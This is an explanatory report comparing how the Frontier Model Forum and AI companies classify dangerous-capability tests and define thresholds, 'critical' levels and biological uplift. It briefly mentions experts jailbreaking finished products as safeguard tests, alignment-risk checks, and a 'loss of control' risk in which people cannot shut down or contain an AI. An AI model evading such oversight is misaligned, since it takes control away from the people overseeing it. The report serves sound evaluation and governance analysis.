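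A trial is still an imperfect measure and can overstate or understate the danger. For legal and safety reasons, testers have to replace the most dangerous parts of the task with harmless stand-ins. A trial can overstate the danger because it gives volunteers a clear goal, and sometimes a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. A small trial can also miss a real effect. Suppose four of twenty novices succeed with the model and two of twenty succeed without it. The success rate has doubled, but if the same six people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment alone would have put at least four of them in the model's group about one time in three.

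Estimating risk from a difference between groups requires more assumptions. The Forum suggests combining the difference with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions. An increase of ten percentage points in the success rate matters much more if ten thousand people would try than if ten would. The Forum reports no consensus on how to calculate the risk.

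Cost also limits threat simulations. The Forum suggests that companies might run them periodically to assess risk in general, then transfer the result to representative models. But transferring a result from one model to another is a relative capability assessment, and has the weaknesses of that method.

The Forum suggests that companies start with the comparison, which takes fewer resources, and move to the more demanding simulation only if they need to, but adds that practice is often less tidy. It presents all three kinds of test mainly as ways to establish that a model's risk before safeguards is low, and says much less about how a company would establish that a model has crossed a threshold. When a model gets past every bottleneck that experts can name, developers may add precautionary safeguards or test further. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025. A summary of its *System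 card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help that calls for its ASL-3 protections, and so released the model under them. Another company with the same results might have announced that its model had reached the threshold, or that it had not yet done so, and the Forum's terms would fit any of these statements.

### Two published tests under every scheme

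A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, usually including the results of its safety tests. The Forum cites a test from OpenAI's card for Deep Research, an agent that does research on the web, as an example of a bottleneck assessment. The test consists of virology troubleshooting questions that use more than text, with medical professionals' scores for comparison. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a different type of test in its contents, an "ASL-4 virology protocol uplift trial". The table classifies both tests. Only the "bottleneck" label for the OpenAI test comes from the Forum itself, and the other labels follow from its definitions.

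| Scheme | OpenAI's virology questions | Anthropic's virology protocol trial |
|---|---|---|
| General taxonomy, by method | benchmark | controlled trial |
| General taxonomy, by objective | maximal capability, if the protections were off | uplift study, and also either maximal capability or safeguard |
| Biological taxonomy, by method | benchmark | controlled study |
| Biological taxonomy, by domain | hazardous knowledge or scientific reasoning | hazardous knowledge |
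| April 2025 assessments | bottleneck | bottleneck or threat simulation |

The tests' methods are easy to classify, but everything else is debatable. OpenAI's questions fall under hazardous knowledge because the Forum includes practical knowledge of how to troubleshoot a step in that domain. They also fall under scientific reasoning if they ask people to interpret an image, which the Forum lists as a reasoning skill. This overlap is untidy but not a problem, since the Forum allows a test to have two domains.

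The last row matters more. If the participants in Anthropic's trial work on a single step that most people fail, the trial is a bottleneck assessment. If they work through the core sequence of an attack, it is a threat simulation. If they only write the protocol and do no laboratory work, the trial tests a bottleneck of knowledge but not of skill, even if the protocol is complete. The Forum acknowledges that there "isn't always a precise line" between the two kinds. The distinction matters because the value of a bottleneck assessment, unlike that of a full simulation, depends on whether the experts chose the right obstacle.

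The prefix "ASL-4" in Anthropic's name for the trial shows which level of the company's own policy the result bears on, which no Forum category does. An outsider who wants to know what the trial could change would learn more from that prefix than from the words "controlled trial".

### New categories for cyberattacks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report, expanded the Frontier Model Forum's list of test methods from three to five. It kept benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials, and added two kinds of hacking exercise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent gets a structured security challenge in an isolated environment, such as finding a weakness in a practice machine. A cyber range is a more elaborate simulated network, where the agent has to plan over many steps. Both have limitations. Capture-the-flag exercises specify exactly what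 to look for, and solutions to some of them were already public when developers trained their models. A cyber range may have no defenders fighting back.

The new categories overlap with the old ones. Under the 2024 definition, a set of capture-the-flag challenges with automatic scoring is a benchmark. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that the Forum classifies inconsistently. One Forum report includes it in a list of cyber benchmarks, but a list at the end of the report labels the Cybench paper both a cyber range exercise and a capture-the-flag exercise. For anyone comparing models, having a shared test matters far more than agreeing on its category.

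"Uplift study" also changed category. It was an objective in December 2024, but in the cyber report it is another name for the controlled trial. This removes the duplication, although the Forum didn't revise the earlier taxonomy to match.

The change to "safeguard evaluation" causes more trouble. The cyber report uses the term for one type of benchmark, and later for structured testing of how a model responds to potentially harmful requests. It treats red-teaming of the safeguards as a separate approach. When experts try to jailbreak the finished product, the general taxonomy of 2024 classifies this as a safeguard evaluation, because the objective is to test the safeguards, while the cyber report classifies it as red-teaming. A company that says it has completed its safeguard evaluations could therefore mean that experts attacked the product for weeks, or that software sent it a list of forbidden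 questions.

Bottleneck assessments also changed between the two reports. The Forum's later report recommends them for cyber and lists five tasks for testers to check, to see whether a model performs them "significantly better than other available baseline resources". In April 2025, the usual comparison was with a human expert. One of the five tasks is to autonomously plan and carry out an entire attack on a well-defended target. But the April 2025 report gave a very similar task, developing complete attack chains without human guidance, as an example of a threat simulation.

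The Forum applied its labels to public documents again, and those of its members from 2025 look like this:

| Company | Document | Methods, in the Forum's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation | capture the flag, capability benchmark, knowledge benchmark |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card | capture the flag, cyber range |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card | capture the flag, knowledge benchmark |
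| Google | Gemini 3 Pro framework report | capture the flag |
| Meta | Code World Model preparedness report | capability benchmark |
| OpenAI | Deep Research card | capture the flag, cyber range |

None of the listed tests is labeled an "uplift study", though several members, including Amazon and Google, word their cyber thresholds in terms of the uplift a model gives people. The list is incomplete, so there may be uplift trials elsewhere. For these models, however, the companies seem to have inferred how much a model would help a person from what it could do on its own. The Forum wrote that developers give models different tools and prompts in these exercises because there is no standard, which makes results hard to compare between companies.

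### Whether system cards use the Forum's terms

Anthropic's cards use the older vocabulary in roughly the Forum's sense. The contents list for Claude Opus 4.6 has two uplift trials, expert red teaming and a group of "automated evaluations", which are effectively benchmarks. The card's abstract also mentions "tests of model safeguards". An earlier Anthropic card has ten headings for biological test results, including an uplift trial, expert red teaming and part of the public benchmark LAB-Bench. None of the ten contains "relative capability", "bottleneck" or "threat simulation", the Forum's names for its three kinds of assessment.

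The Forum's definition of "red teaming" matches company usage less closely than its definition of "uplift trial". In its biological taxonomy, the Forum stressed that red teaming tests existing safeguards in an adversarial setting, but Anthropic includes expert red teaming in its results on the model's biological abilities, as evidence about a capability threshold. The Forum's cyber report allows both uses, which brings its definition closer to the practice of at least one company.

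Anthropic uses what the Forum calls relative capability assessment, whether or not it uses that term. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, that model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning fits the Forum's definition well, but it holds only if Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either.

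Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 extends the method to alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own behaviour. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The Forum's April 2025 report excludes alignment assessment, with good reason, because a less capable model may still behave worse. Anthropic therefore needed to check for new alignment problems as well as compare capabilities.

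Anthropic also uses "uplift" for an overall judgement. In the Sonnet 5 card, it judges that the model gives "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but admits uncertainty. A reader who learned the word from the Forum's taxonomies might mistake this judgement for a trial result.

For the other members, the evidence of adoption comes mostly from the Forum. It has labelled documents by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and it cites tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples for bottleneck assessments. This shows that the categories are broad enough to cover the companies' tests, but not that the companies choose or describe their tests with the categories in mind. Finding "benchmark" or "red teaming" in a card would not prove the Forum's influence either, because the Forum's appendix covers documents published before the taxonomies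 existed.

The cards remain hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard. All three companies had run benchmarks, but each report gave some useful details that the others lacked. The companies used the same name for the method without agreeing on what to disclose about it.

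### What is still preliminary

Both December 2024 taxonomies still have "preliminary" in their titles on the Frontier Model Forum's publications list, which has no revised edition of either. The biological appendix stops at 2024. The Forum had said its next step in biology would be to map specific threat scenarios onto the taxonomy to find gaps in testing, but no later title on the list refers to such a map. It had also promised briefs on the depth and frequency of testing. The April 2025 report partly covers this, with estimates of how long relative capability and bottleneck assessments take and advice on when in a model's development to run assessments.

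The Forum has mostly added new documents alongside its earlier ones. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out which results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards rather than tests. Even in the cyber report, the Forum calls its classification of tests "initial" and its consensus on what counts as evidence for a threshold decision preliminary.

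Two briefs of July 2026 are the hardest to fit into the 2024 scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) states that weapons and cyber tests should measure uplift, with human studies rather than fixed question sets as the foundation. The earlier taxonomies had listed benchmarks and trials without ranking them. The brief also calls for a separate web-search baseline in each language. If less technical material is available in Telugu than in English, a Telugu control group will probably do worse, and the same model will show more uplift in Telugu.

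Language also affects benchmark results. The brief describes a joint test, led by Singapore's AI safety institute, that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Automated graders disagreed materially with human experts in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Two developers could therefore get different scores on the same translated benchmark if one graded the answers with software and the other used human experts.

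The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* asks developers to test agents together with specialised biological software, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. The domain of automated processes comes closest to covering such tests, but the Forum defined it around a single model or system. The brief also calls for tests of whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, which fit none of the four domains well. The Forum predicted in 2024 that new types of test would appear, but its classification does not yet include these.

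The Frontier Model Forum has also helped to produce tests, which may do more for comparability than any of the categories. According to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum supported the Virology Capabilities Test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test to find out whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous virology work. Companies that run it can compare their scores on the same questions, as long as they give their models the same tools and freedom to answer.

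## "Threshold" and "critical" in the companies' frameworks

Each company decides how to respond to a model's score on a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test by comparing its evidence with a threshold in its own framework. The companies agree fairly well on what a threshold is for, and the Frontier Model Forum has described the main kinds, but they agree much less on what "critical" means. Amazon and Google use the word in the name of every threshold, while Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI use it for the top level of their scales, which differ.

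### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 issue brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describes thresholds as "predefined notions of risk" that show when a company has to do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. It describes four kinds: compute, risk, capability and outcome-based thresholds.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply by default once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can check this number in its own records without testing the model. The Forum considers it a poor guide to danger. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, but better algorithms may now let developers build a high-risk model with less. A compute threshold can therefore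 miss a small model with a dangerous skill and lead testers to examine large models that have none. The Forum would use it, at most, to pick out models for closer examination.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aircraft makers can check a design against this limit because they understand how aircraft fail and, unlike AI developers, have long records of failures.

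Suppose the imaginary company promises that its model will add no more than a 1-in-100 chance per year of a successful attack on a water utility. To check this, its staff might assume that 1,000 people would like to attack one, that 1 in 100 of them tries each year, and that the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That makes ten attempts a year, each with an extra 2-in-1,000 chance of success, so the model adds a risk of about 1 in 50 and is over the limit. If only 1 in 1,000 tries, there is one attempt a year, and the added risk of 1 in 500 is well under the limit. The result depends on how many people try, and nobody has good data on that. The Forum adds that somebody would also have to decide how much risk is worth accepting for a model's benefits, and it wants many parties involved in that discussion.

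The imaginary company's rule about guiding a person through most of an attack is a capability threshold. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can look for an ability directly, but they can't tell from the ability alone how people will use the model. A model that only vetted researchers can use and one that anyone can download may cross the same threshold but pose very different risks.

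An outcome-based threshold starts from a harmful result and works back to the model. The Forum took this kind from Meta's framework, whose second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, describes it most clearly. Meta first names a catastrophic outcome, then writes "threat scenarios" that could lead to it, then tests how much a model would contribute to each scenario. For the water utility, the outcome might be a city without safe drinking water for a month, and one of several scenarios might be a break-in by someone with modest computer skills. Meta argues that catastrophes change less than models do, so a list of outcomes stays useful longer than a list of abilities. The drawback, as the Forum noted in May 2025, is that complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write and test.

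In practice, outcome-based and capability thresholds are similar. Meta attaches "enabling capabilities", such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, to its scenarios and uses them as triggers for further testing. Companies with capability thresholds also have scenarios in mind when they choose the capabilities. The main difference is that Meta can consider its release plans when it sets a model's level.

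Capability thresholds are the most common kind, and the Forum calls them "an effective compromise". Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, while risk is what everyone cares about but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability falls between the two in both ease of measurement and relevance to danger. This is a sensible practical argument, but it only shows that capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds. They can still be hard to apply, as Anthropic found in biology, and the Forum lists how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

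Companies also mix different kinds of threshold. In the Forum's table of May 2025, Google's threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons was a substantial increase in a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. In version 3.0 of Google's framework, which METR quoted that December, the threshold had become help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Google still calls this a capability level, but a tester who took the wording literally would need the kind of risk estimate that the Forum considers unreliable.

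### An enabling threshold and an acceptable threshold

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), its members' frameworks typically have two thresholds in sequence.

An enabling capability threshold is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. A model that crosses it isn't necessarily dangerous in the setting the company has planned, but the company has reason to assess it more rigorously and protect it better. Once the safeguards are in place, the company uses an acceptable development or deployment threshold to decide whether it can go on training the model or release it.

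At the imaginary company, the specialists who judged the 14 completed tasks applied the enabling threshold, and the managers who judged the 3 successful attempts applied the acceptable threshold.

The two-step scheme also removes the conflict in the Seoul commitments, which have a single threshold for both steps. With two thresholds, a company can admit that a model has crossed the enabling threshold and release it without contradicting itself.

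Each member has its own terms for the two steps:

| Company | Enabling threshold | Acceptable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| Anthropic | "Capability Thresholds" | the company's "Safeguards Assessment" shows that risks are adequately mitigated |
| Google | "Critical Capability Levels" | safeguards have brought the risk to "an acceptable level" |
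| Meta | "enabling capabilities" for each threat scenario | the model's risk level: "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" |
| Microsoft | "Capability Thresholds" | safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| OpenAI | "Capability Thresholds" | safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" |

The Forum drew this comparison in 2025 but gave no example of Google's acceptable threshold, so that entry comes from METR's excerpts. The middle column lists the proper names of the enabling thresholds, most of them nearly identical. Each name refers to a described ability that testers can at least try to check. The right-hand column relies largely on adverbs such as "appropriately", "effectively" and "sufficiently", which leave the standard to whoever makes the decision. Amazon is a little more specific, giving the example of stopping malicious users from reliably accessing the dangerous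 ability.

OpenAI has said more about who decides than about what they should decide. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Forum wrote that deciding how much risk to accept in return for benefits ultimately requires public discussion and input from many groups. No public body has made that decision for these risks, so for now each company's managers make it.

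An acceptable threshold can also move. In the same 2025 announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Rules based only on the risk each new model adds could lead to what the Forum's report calls "risk creep". If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 5% of its previous level, no single company has added much, but the chance has risen by more than 60%. The opposite policy is to fix the acceptable level permanently, which the Forum warned could handicap a careful company whose rivals are less strict.

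Meta fits the table less neatly than the others. The Forum placed Meta's risk levels in the acceptable column because they depend on how Meta plans to release the model. But in the second version, Meta describes the levels as its assessment of a model's risk before safeguards, which is what an enabling threshold measures. The definition of "Critical" then adds a case in which the risk "cannot be mitigated", which Meta could learn only by trying safeguards. Its scale therefore covers both steps. A "High" rating describes the model without safeguards, and Meta may release that model once safeguards have reduced its risk to that of a "moderate or lower" one.

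### What "critical" names

Google and Amazon use "critical" as physicists do in "critical temperature", for the point at which something changes. All their thresholds are critical, because a less important point would not count as a threshold. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI use "critical" as a grade. Microsoft's grades are low, medium, high and critical, the same words computer security specialists use to rate software flaws.

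The next table compares how the companies use the word. The entries for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are based on the versions of their frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, and these companies revise their documents often. OpenAI's entry is based on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it was still applying in September 2026, and Meta's is based on the second version of its framework.

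| Company | What "critical" names | Rank | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "Critical Capability Level", the general name for its thresholds | none; it numbers some thresholds, such as "CBRN uplift level 1" | safeguards, with release and development on hold until the risk is acceptable |
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Threshold", the general name for its thresholds | none; a model has crossed the threshold or it hasn't | safeguards before release |
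| Microsoft | the risk level of one dangerous ability | highest of four | decisions on safeguards and release, with a halt if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Meta | the risk level of the whole model before safeguards | highest of three | further development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and release only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
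| OpenAI | the ability level of a model in one category, such as cybersecurity | higher of two | safeguards while the model is still in development, as well as before release |
| Anthropic, for comparison | no level; it numbers its thresholds, formerly CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for weapons, now CB-1 and CB-2 | the larger number is the higher threshold | a set of protections for each threshold |

OpenAI separates its two levels by the kind of harm, not the amount. It describes "High" as an ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. In biology, a model that helped an expert create a highly dangerous new agent would be "Critical", while one that helped novices make known weapons would still be "High", however many people it helped. Microsoft's top level is broader because it includes both dangers.

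A model can reach Meta's "Critical" level in two ways. The first is if further development alone could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, before any release. The second is if releasing the model could enable an otherwise impossible scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the kind of release it has planned. The release plan matters most for open models, because a company that publishes a model's files can't monitor users or stop them from removing the protections. An ability that is manageable behind a monitored service could therefore be "Critical" in an open release.

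OpenAI defined its "Critical" level before it had settled what the level required, and it was still working out the details when it had a model to which they applied. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, the company had not yet specified its responses to "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does require safeguards for such models during development, but only as a general rule that doesn't specify what to build. In August 2026 the company had a model, Astra, that might have reached the level in cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks, and on 18 August it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it designated Astra "Critical".

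OpenAI also uses "critical" in other senses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal purposes, has no "Critical" capability level, but it refers to "critical systems" that an attacker might target and to "critical safety incidents", a term from California law for events that a developer may have to report.

### One ability under six schemes

Biology best shows the practical consequences of the differences in rank, because the members' thresholds there are so similar. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) reports that its members had converged on slight variations of one core threshold. A model crosses that threshold if, compared with other resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. An appendix quotes each member's wording.

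Suppose testers find that a new model gives serious help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI would rate this model "High", the lower of its two levels. Microsoft would rate it "Critical", the highest of four. The model would cross Amazon's only threshold for such weapons, which is also called "critical", and would probably reach a Critical Capability Level at Google. In May 2025, Anthropic would have said that it had reached CBRN-3, the lower of the company's two thresholds. Meta could rate it "High" or "Critical", depending on how much the model contributes and how the company plans to release it.

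The Forum's own text makes the comparison more confusing because it also uses "critical" in the ordinary sense of "important". It describes a model that meaningfully helps low-skilled people as crossing "a critical biosafety threshold", but in the appendix OpenAI lists the same ability one level below "Critical".

The companies divide people up differently, so whether their ratings agree in this example depends on who the volunteers are. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft distinguishes a low-skilled person from a medium-skilled one, such as someone with a science education, and rates meaningful help for the medium-skilled person with a known weapon as only "High". A second-year biology student might count as a novice at OpenAI and as medium-skilled at Microsoft, and then both companies would say "High". If the volunteers had no scientific training,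 Microsoft would instead say "Critical".

A model that Microsoft rates "Critical" might have exactly the same ability as one that the other company rates "High". The two ratings might also have much the same consequences, because each company would add safeguards before releasing its model. But if the companies published their findings together, a journalist would probably write that Microsoft's model is more dangerous, since "Critical" sounds worse than "High".

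The denials are harder to spot and more likely to mislead, because they sound equally reassuring from Amazon and OpenAI but Amazon's rule out much more. If Amazon announces that its model has not crossed a critical threshold for biological weapons, it means that the model does not give novices serious help. If OpenAI announces that its model has not reached "Critical", the model may well give novices serious help, which OpenAI would rate only "High".

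A law that relied on the companies' own labels could leave a gap. If it required companies to report every model they rate "critical" for biological weapons, Amazon would have to report a model that helps novices make known weapons, while OpenAI would only have to report one that could help experts create highly dangerous new agents or run the whole production process without people. The regulator would receive fewer reports from OpenAI and might conclude that its models were safer. Basing the requirement on a specific capability instead of the label would avoid this problem.

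News reports have blurred some of these distinctions. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI uses "High" for a level of ability, which it judges before adding safeguards. It releases models at that level once it considers the safeguards sufficient. A reader of the report could easily think that OpenAI planned to sell a product it considered highly risky. The phrase would have been closer to Microsoft's own wording, because Microsoft's levels describe risk.

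OpenAI's statements about Astra also differed in certainty. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical abilities. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, turned out to be right about Astra, but it appeared while OpenAI was still saying only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

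A company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it "cannot rule out" that the model has done so. OpenAI has written that it has done this even without direct evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A label applied as a precaution reflects the company's uncertainty as well as the model's ability, so a rival with better tests or a lower standard of caution could clear an equally capable model.

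### New names and new levels, 2025 and 2026

The comparisons above also go out of date because the companies keep changing their frameworks. OpenAI made the biggest change to its levels in April 2025, when the second version of its framework dropped "Low" and "Medium" and kept only "High" and "Critical". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the case for dropping the lower two: neither label led to any action, because every model was at least "Low" and everyone had agreed that "Medium" models were fit for release. Its author still regretted the loss, because the lower levels had given outsiders a rough way to follow a model's progress towards danger.

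That objection is a good one. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "Medium" for biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. Under the second version, a model like that and a model with no useful biological knowledge would both fall below "High". People outside the company lost a warning that models were approaching a threshold, although OpenAI continued to publish test results with its releases.

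OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". They presumably meant "critical" in its everyday sense, but a reader who knew OpenAI's levels might have thought the company had rated persuasion "Critical" and then downgraded it. OpenAI had instead decided that the risk didn't belong on the scale. Google included harmful manipulation in its own framework that same year.

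OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May to explain how the company meets the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation as one of four risks but defines no levels for it yet. It has three numbered tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of "High" and "Critical" almost word for word. Tier 1 covers models that give minor help to experts, which restores something like the old "Low" and "Medium" levels.

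OpenAI therefore has two sets of labels for the same abilities. Its legal document covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define the severity of harm differently. The legal document also shares its title with Microsoft's "Frontier Governance Framework", which existed a year earlier. The phrase "critical under the Frontier Governance Framework" has a meaning only for Microsoft's models.

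The tiers may soon need another revision. The EU code, as METR quotes it, requires at least one risk tier "that has not been reached by the model". OpenAI's plain-language account of why Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity closely matches its description of Tier 3, the top tier. If Astra is at Tier 3 and OpenAI offers it in the EU under the code, the company would seem to need a Tier 4.

Meta changed its framework's name, its threshold and its response. The document was called the "Frontier AI Framework" when METR compared policies in December 2025, and the second version is called the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". (The old title is still a legal term, which OpenAI uses for its own document under the Californian law.) Meta added loss of control as a third area of risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By this it means situations in which people can no longer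 direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

Meta's threshold is now easier to cross. In the first version, Meta looked at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning nobody could carry it out without the model. In the second, it generally looks at whether the model could "substantially contribute". If a model would make an attack far easier but a determined attacker could already succeed with other tools, arguably only the newer wording applies. Meta kept "uniquely enable" for only one route to "Critical".

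Meta's response to "Critical" has become more flexible. In the first version, Meta promised that if a model reached this level and could not be made safe, "we will stop development". In the second, it promises to "implement the measures" in a table, where the entry for "Critical" is "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds. Meta explains that the security a "Critical" model needs is incompatible with active development, because developers need broad access, and that it will continue only once it has validated safeguards. However, the standard for continuing varies within the document. The table allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's promise to protect the model's files still has the condition "commercially practicable" at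 "Critical", but not at "High".

Both of Meta's changes affect comparisons over time. If its next model is rated "High", the model may be more capable than the last one, or the threshold may be lower. Meta has published only part of what an outsider would need to tell these explanations apart, because it withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios for security reasons.

Anthropic also changed its numbering. Version 2.2 of its policy used CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, but its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are now CB-1 and CB-2. Because the new numbers start from 1, a reader could mistake CB-2 for a less serious threshold than CBRN-3, although CB-2 is the higher of the current pair.

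OpenAI's next framework may be quite different. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company was working on a framework to codify this. The training run itself would then trigger the requirement, whatever capability level the model had reached.

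Around the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a limit. The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

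This would be a proxy for general ability, closer to a compute threshold than to a description of a dangerous skill. Like a compute threshold, it has the advantage of producing one figure that every company could report. But two laboratories can measure it on different texts and split those texts into different pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to encourage a common standard, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

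## "Uplift" in the thresholds for biological weapons

The companies have no common standard for biological weapons, but they seem closer to agreement there than in any other area. In its May 2025 biosafety brief, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus among its members on a threshold of significant help to people with little scientific training.

Uplift is a comparison, so any statement about it has four parts: the actor who gets help, the degree of help, the baseline of tools the actor would otherwise have used, and the result the actor wants. Two companies that define one part differently can reach different conclusions about the same model.

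### Six definitions, part by part

The table breaks down the members' thresholds as the Forum quoted them in May 2025. For companies with several levels, it uses the level that covers people with the least training. The Forum's brief doesn't spell out Meta's and Microsoft's baselines, so those two entries come from its June 2025 report.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what | To do what |
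|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a "non-subject matter expert" | "material uplift" through expert-level instruction | other publicly available research or tools | "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon |
| Anthropic | people with "basic STEM backgrounds", funding and up to a year | "significantly assist" | online resources of 2023 | obtain, produce or deploy a weapon |
| Google | a "low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase in ability" | not stated | cause a mass casualty event |
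| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skill | enough to succeed | existing tools, including other frontier models | complete complex chemical and biological workflows |
| Microsoft | a "low-skilled actor" | "significantly lowers the barriers" | tools and information available now, including downloadable models | develop and deliver a known threat |
| OpenAI | a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | tools available in 2021 | create a known biological or chemical threat |

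The actors described in the thresholds differ in resources and time as well as skill. Google's phrase concerns resources, so read literally it covers a trained biologist with no money but not a wealthy beginner. Amazon's would include a professor of physics. Anthropic assumes attackers with funding and a year to work, and a person may get much more out of a model in a year than in a weekend. The Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people, and the companies' thresholds for experts vary more.

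None of the six definitions contains a number. The Forum wrote that every threshold describes the degree of help with "significant", "meaningful" or "material", that nobody has defined these words precisely, and that each developer therefore has to judge how much uplift is too much. It warned that this could make results hard to compare between organisations, and it listed the meaning of "significantly enable" among its open questions.

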